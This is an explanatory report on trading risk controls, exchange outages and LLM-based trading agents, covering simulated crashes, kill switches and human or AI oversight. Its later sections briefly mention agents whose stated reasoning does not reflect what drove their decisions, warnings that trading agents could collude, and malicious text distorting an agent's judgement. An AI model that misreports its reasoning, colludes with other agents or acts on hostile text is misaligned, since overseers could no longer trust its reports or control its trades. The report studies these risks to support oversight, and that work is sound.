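An exchange can cancel a firm's orders when the firm can't. With cancel on disconnect, it does so when the connection between them fails. The firm's and the exchange's computers send each other regular "heartbeat" messages, and the exchange treats several missed messages in a row as a failure. If the messages are sent once a second and the exchange waits for three missed messages, old quotes can remain in the market for about three seconds. A shorter wait would remove them sooner, but a brief network fault could then cause the exchange to cancel thousands of good quotes. Heartbeats show only that the connection works, so a program that sends absurd prices over a working connection won't trigger cancel on disconnect.

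*Best Practices for Exchange Risk Controls*, a presentation by the futures industry trade association FIA, notes that controls can sit with the trader, the broker or the exchange. An exchange's kill switch is useful when the firm's own switch depends on the faulty system. But it covers only that exchange, so a firm that quotes on 17 exchanges might need 17 separate actions.

The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) set broad principles for exchanges rather than detailed requirements to use the tools in the CFTC's 2013 consultation. By then, the regulator believed that exchanges were already addressing most, if not all, of the risks to their platforms, with tools that included kill switches, cancel on disconnect and drop copies.

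### When the exchange itself stops

An exchange outage creates a different restart problem, because traders may not know what happened to their orders. Suppose a broker has sent an order to sell 10,000 shares and the exchange fails before confirming a trade. If the broker sells the shares elsewhere and the first order turns out to have traded, the broker has sold 20,000.

*Market Outages* (2024), a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, surveyed 24 authorities about the exchanges that list shares in their jurisdictions. The authorities reported 42 outages between 2018 and 2022, including 16 in 2018 and three in 2022. Software caused most, and one followed a false fire alarm. Most exchanges resumed trading in the same session from their main site, usually with an auction. One reason for failing to do so was a similar fault in the backup.

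In most places with other trading venues, little trading moved to them when an exchange failed, partly because traders were unsure about orders and didn't trust old prices. More trading moved where a consolidated feed combined prices from all venues. This may help explain why trading in NYSE-listed shares continued elsewhere when the NYSE failed in July 2015.

IOSCO suggests that exchanges publish an outage plan, tell all traders at the same time what has happened to their orders, and give enough notice before reopening. An exchange could also wait until enough firms have reconnected, measured by their number or by their usual share of trading. In the ten-firm example, the smallest number that would work is four. Real exchanges don't know the right number, so any minimum they set is partly a guess. Waiting for more firms makes a stable reopening more likely but prolongs the outage.

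By 2024, 35 European exchanges had adopted their trade association's outage principles. IOSCO's suggestions are also voluntary, and IOSCO did not test whether exchanges that followed them recovered faster.

### What supervisors found, and what firms can rehearse

The FCA's 2025 review covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in organisation and testing. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some had out-of-date policies. Some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, which could delay staff in taking over from an algorithm. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required two of the firms to confirm formally that they would make improvements (*Information on algorithmic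 trading controls*, 2025).

The review relied on the firms' documents, data and meetings, and its published findings don't cover kill switches, takeover times or restarts. So it is good evidence that firms have order checks but weak evidence that they can recover from a stop.

National supervisors examined firms' order checks across the EU in 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022. ESMA reported that most firms had the checks, but their quality and management varied. It now expects firms to test the checks before use, after major changes and after any incident that suggests they aren't working as designed. It also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch or alert triggers.

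EU law also requires an annual stress test, in which a firm's systems must handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. If volume had peaked at three times its normal level, the test would cover six times the normal level, which is less than the nearly tenfold rise on 6 May 2010.

Firms must also test their plans for shutdowns and other disruptions every year. But at that rate, a firm would need 30 years to collect the 30 successes in the earlier drill example.

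Capacity, connections and order checks are the easiest parts to test, because a computer can repeat the same test thousands of times. Firms rely mostly on judgement to choose the sizes in a staged restart, the ranking of securities and the rules for approval. The drills described earlier could test these choices too, if they included wrong positions and late cancellations and continued until the program was trading at normal size again.

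A firm cannot test on its own whether enough competitors will return to the market when it does. Some exchanges already rehearse outages with their members, and the regulators in IOSCO's survey reported that these exercises had helped markets prepare. Firms could also use these rehearsals to restart at different times and sizes, and measure when the order book becomes deep enough for all of them to stay.

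## Trading agents built on AI models, and AI in the operator's place

A conventional trading program follows rules that people wrote, so an operator can look up which limit stopped it and what would let it restart. Some newer systems leave decisions to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write. Developers call such a system an agent if it can also act, for example by sending orders.

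These agents are slow. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular free system in which several model-based analysts debate each trade. Even in its fastest setting, it took more than 240 seconds per decision, about twice as long as the 115-second human takeover in the earlier example.

Trading agents built on AI models are also hard to predict. A model can give different answers to the same question, so an operator has to estimate from repeated trials how likely it is to sell. Trials based on past events can mislead. Wang and Saxena showed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a famous false news report from 2013, and it sold in 28% of cases. When they changed one name in the report, it sold in 96%, so it had probably learned about the original hoax in training. A model that does well in a drill based on the 2010 crash might do so only because it learned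 about the crash in training.

Asking an agent for its reasons helps only partly. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that agents' stated reasons were consistent with their forecasts and trades. But *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites other research in which agents' stated reasoning was not a reliable guide to what drove their decisions.

Many agents also use the same few models. If the views of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth fewer independent investors than their number suggests:

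effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Kohli's estimates imply a correlation between agents (ρ) of about 0.49, based on how similarly different models behave and how concentrated the market is. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent investors, and a million agents to about 2.0. Even if no provider had a large market share, a million agents would be equivalent to only about 3.5, because models from different companies tend to agree.

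### How far such agents are in use

Adoption of trading agents is most visible among private investors. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey by the financial website Investing.com, in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Because the survey came from a financial website, its respondents may be keener on such tools than most investors.

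Professional firms seem more cautious. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026). A survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, asked how much freedom agents had. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results:

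| What the agents may do | Share of responding firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial services in general, so it doesn't show how many of these agents trade. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole UK financial system, judged that agents still had a limited role in systemically important functions.

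A system that needs minutes per decision can't do the job of a market maker that has to cancel quotes within microseconds. So for now, language-model agents are more likely to add to sudden buying or selling than to replace the programs that supply liquidity.

### Hundreds of agents in one simulated market

Wang and Saxena tested what could happen if many agents owned the same share. They first gave three models a position of 300 shares and a series of market situations. After a false report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without bad news, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

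They then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that followed these measured patterns and decided every 240 seconds. Other traders bought whenever the share was too cheap, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar below $100. If selling continues steadily, the price settles where these traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

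A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a calculated fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. Four hundred agents also own 120,000 shares, but after the false report they all decide within four minutes. If they all sell, that is 500 shares a second, which gives a calculated fall of $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, averaging about 9.6%, probably because each agent's 300 shares arrived in a single order.

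As in the ten-firm example, there was a tipping point. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of the simulations. With 200 agents it did so in 92%, and with 300 in all of them.

Wang and Saxena tried three controls:

- A price-triggered freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within 60 seconds.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and a position limit caps its holding at 300 shares.
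- A source check lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the last row, limit up-limit down, the existing US system of price bands and pauses, replaces these controls.

| Controls | False report | Gradual selling by others | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
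| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit up-limit down only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Only the freeze worked well by itself against all three shocks. The source check had no effect when agents reacted to prices instead of news. Limit up-limit down never paused trading after the false report, because the five-minute average that sets its bands fell along with the price.

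The simulated market was thin, but a deeper one only raised the number of agents needed for a crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, though they would all have to own the same share and respond like the same model. The timing of decisions mattered more. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of simulations instead of 100%, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%.

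In this market, the traders who buy cheap shares never leave and the agents mostly add to the selling, so stopping the agents can do little harm. A freeze that also stopped market makers' programs would remove buyers, as the integrity pauses of 2010 did. The results support quickly freezing programs that take liquidity, but not programs that supply it.

### Why a loss limit should halt an agent

When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss order that sold the position at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulations. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales triggered more. If all 400 agents reached the threshold together and sold their 120,000 shares at once, the price would drop by $48, even at the simulated market's calm rate of $0.0004 per share sold.

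The stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so even with it switched on, the price collapsed in all 150 simulations of the 2010-style crash.

A halted agent still owns its shares, so it will lose more if the bad news is true. Wang and Saxena also simulated a real 8% drop in the share's value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price roughly another 10% below its new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

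In this test, the share's value drops once and then stays constant. In a long decline, halting could cost more than selling early. Halting is also less suitable for an agent that trades with borrowed money, because the lender or exchange may sell the position anyway, as crypto exchanges did in October 2025.

### A fast rule outside a slow model

If the model has to decide whether to stop, a four-minute decision comes too late for most flash events, and a faster model doesn't solve the problem. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, they sold into the fall sooner, and the 2010-style crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. With the freeze and the limits, the fall was 9.2%, the same as without any agents.

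Another reason to keep the rule outside the model is that an agent reads text from strangers. False or malicious text can distort its judgement, including about whether to stop. A rule that uses only the broker's prices and positions does not take this text as input.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These findings are weaker evidence about agents in real use, because none of the public code could send an order to a broker. A regulated firm that connected such an agent to a market would already need order limits and, in the EU, a kill switch.

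A drawback of the freeze is that the agents' own trades can set it off in calm markets. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, that is about six and 24 minutes of the hour. A fall of three standard deviations, a measure of how much the price normally moves, triggered the freeze. Raising the threshold to five reduced the halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Together with the loss and position limits, the looser freeze still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

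### Could a variety of agents steady the market?

AI traders might steady prices if they differed enough from one another, or if some of them bought when others rushed to sell. The simulations offer some support for this. The 2010-style crash reached 12.8% with a mixture of the three models, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek alone. The fall was smaller mainly because Luna ignored prices. But it was still worse than with no agents, and the mixture hardly helped against the false report, which all three models tended to treat as true.

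Giving the agents different investment styles, such as long-term saver or value investor, helped more. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report then caused a crash in only 4% of simulations, but with 400 it still caused one every time. The variety also created a problem with Luna agents, which had not reacted to prices before. Some now had instructions to follow trends, and 400 Luna agents deepened the 2010-style crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

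Ouyang and Sui offer better evidence that instructions can make agents steadier. They set up auctions in which agents built on 14 different models traded a share with a constant value of 14 units. The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue, as people often do, and this helped produce bubbles. The bubbles were much smaller when instructions suppressed such habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. A regulator could in principle require steadying instructions, but these work only while the model follows them. The auctions also tested bubbles that built up over many rounds, not a sudden shortage of buyers.

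Kohli's results suggest that variety in timing matters more than variety in models. In a simulation of AI-advised investors trading 20 shares, using more model providers did not reduce market-wide selling. The models' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The heavy selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's risk at the same time when prices became volatile. Varying those rules, spreading trades over several days and capping total selling made the worst five-day falls caused by the agents 63% smaller.

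Both simulations therefore support making agents act at different times. Their agreement is encouraging because Kohli's model works in days and Wang and Saxena's in seconds. However, the traders in both are invented, and neither simulation includes market makers who decide for themselves whether to stay.

### Could an AI do the operator's diagnosis?

A model could also help the operator instead of trading. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2026) tested part of this job by asking models how to protect a simulated market from an imminent crash. A large sale would hit the market, and then a market maker might reduce its orders and a trader with borrowed money might have to sell. The strength of these two reactions varied between simulated markets.

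The model had to choose one of two measures before the sale. It could make the indebted trader sell half its position in advance, leaving less to sell in the crash, or place a standing buy order to replace some of the market maker's missing liquidity. Before choosing, it could run up to eight experiments on a copy of the market with different random events.

Lu and colleagues then simulated both measures and scored each by how far and how long the price stayed down, plus the trading fees. Regret is the difference between the better score and the score of the model's choice. If advance selling scores −40 and the standing order scores −50, choosing the standing order gives a regret of 10. GPT-5.6 Luna had the following results in 24 new markets, each tested twice:

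| Information available to Luna | Better choice, out of 48 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the market only | 30 | 8.9 |
| Fixed results based on an unrelated market | 33 | 6.5 |
| Experiments on a copy with traders who adapt | 37 | 3.8 |
| Experiments on a simpler copy | 44 | 2.7 |

Tossing a coin would give about 24 better choices, so the description alone did not help much. Experiments on the copy with adaptive traders reduced average regret by 57%. But the improvement over the unrelated results was not statistically clear, so some of the benefit may have come from general information about crashes.

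Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, produced too few decisions for a fair comparison. An infrastructure failure stopped many of Sol's attempts, but Terra returned no answer in 110 of 192 cases. An operator who failed to answer more than half the time would be of little use, however good the other answers were. In an earlier round, with markets the researchers had already examined, every attempt produced a decision, and all four models tested did better with experiments.

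A simple rule may be enough once the experiments have been run. In that earlier round, a rule that picked whichever measure had the higher full score on the copy of the market was right in 46 or 47 of 48 cases. The comparison with the models is not quite fair, because they had only summaries. Still, it suggests that much of the value comes from having a good copy of the market. No real firm has one, because a firm can't see its competitors' limits or how much their customers still want to sell.

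CrashGym also leaves out time pressure. Its market pauses until the model responds, and Lu and colleagues did not measure response times. In the earlier takeover example, diagnosis took 60 of the 115 seconds. If an AI did it in five seconds, the takeover would still take 60 seconds, because a person would have to notice the alarm, get approval and enter the first quote. That is too slow for a fall like sterling's 38-second drop in 2016.

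An AI could probably help more with diagnosis when minutes or hours are available. A model that flagged Knight Capital's unread emails in 2012, or linked Citigroup's two rejected orders in 2018, might have prevented those losses without any authority to trade. These experiments also did not use the newest models, and later ones may diagnose problems faster and more reliably.

### Who would supervise the AI operator?

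To save more time, the firm would have to let the AI act on its diagnosis. An operator who must approve each action within seconds can check very little. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice also applies, because the operator would no longer even practise diagnosis but would still have to take over when the AI was confused.

A second AI could check the first, but similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second AI catches less than half of the faults the first one misses.

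Firms could also use the same AI operator. In the ten-firm example, the market recovered only if enough firms were in it at the same time, so identical operators that all restarted at once would help. But if the operators all misclassified a real price as false, every firm would stay out.

A more cautious arrangement would let the AI stop a program or reduce its limits immediately, and restart it at a small size within fixed loss limits. A person would have to approve anything larger. The fixed limits would constrain the AI during the first seconds, when no person can supervise it.

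### What regulators say about human oversight

Official opinion has changed quickly. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* pointed to firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms as ways to control AI agents. That October, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

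Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Members of Parliament had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one of these, Project Logos, the Bank and the innovation arm of the BIS are using a simulated market to study AI agents as portfolio managers.

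The main disagreement is over whether people should approve what agents do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping markets of AI agents separate from the real financial system, with people checking transactions before they take effect outside. Breeden thinks that relying on a person to approve every action is "unlikely to be realistic". A simple calculation supports this view. If 400 agents each make a decision every four minutes, they make 6,000 an hour. Checking each one for ten seconds would fully occupy about 17 people, and ten seconds is hardly enough to find out whether a news report is true.

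International bodies have focused on similar behaviour and on firms' controls. According to Kohli, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, were among those that warned in 2024 about herding and dependence on a few providers. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 good practices, including management oversight, testing and incident management. Kohli also describes a theoretical model by Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) in which AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. Shared data, speed and the advantage of acting when others act all contribute.

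Breeden has also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. If such a switch stopped all trading, it would also shut out slower investors, who were important buyers when many shares fell together in Paris in 2013. If it stopped only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and it would still miss orders from a person who copies an agent's advice into an ordinary trading app.
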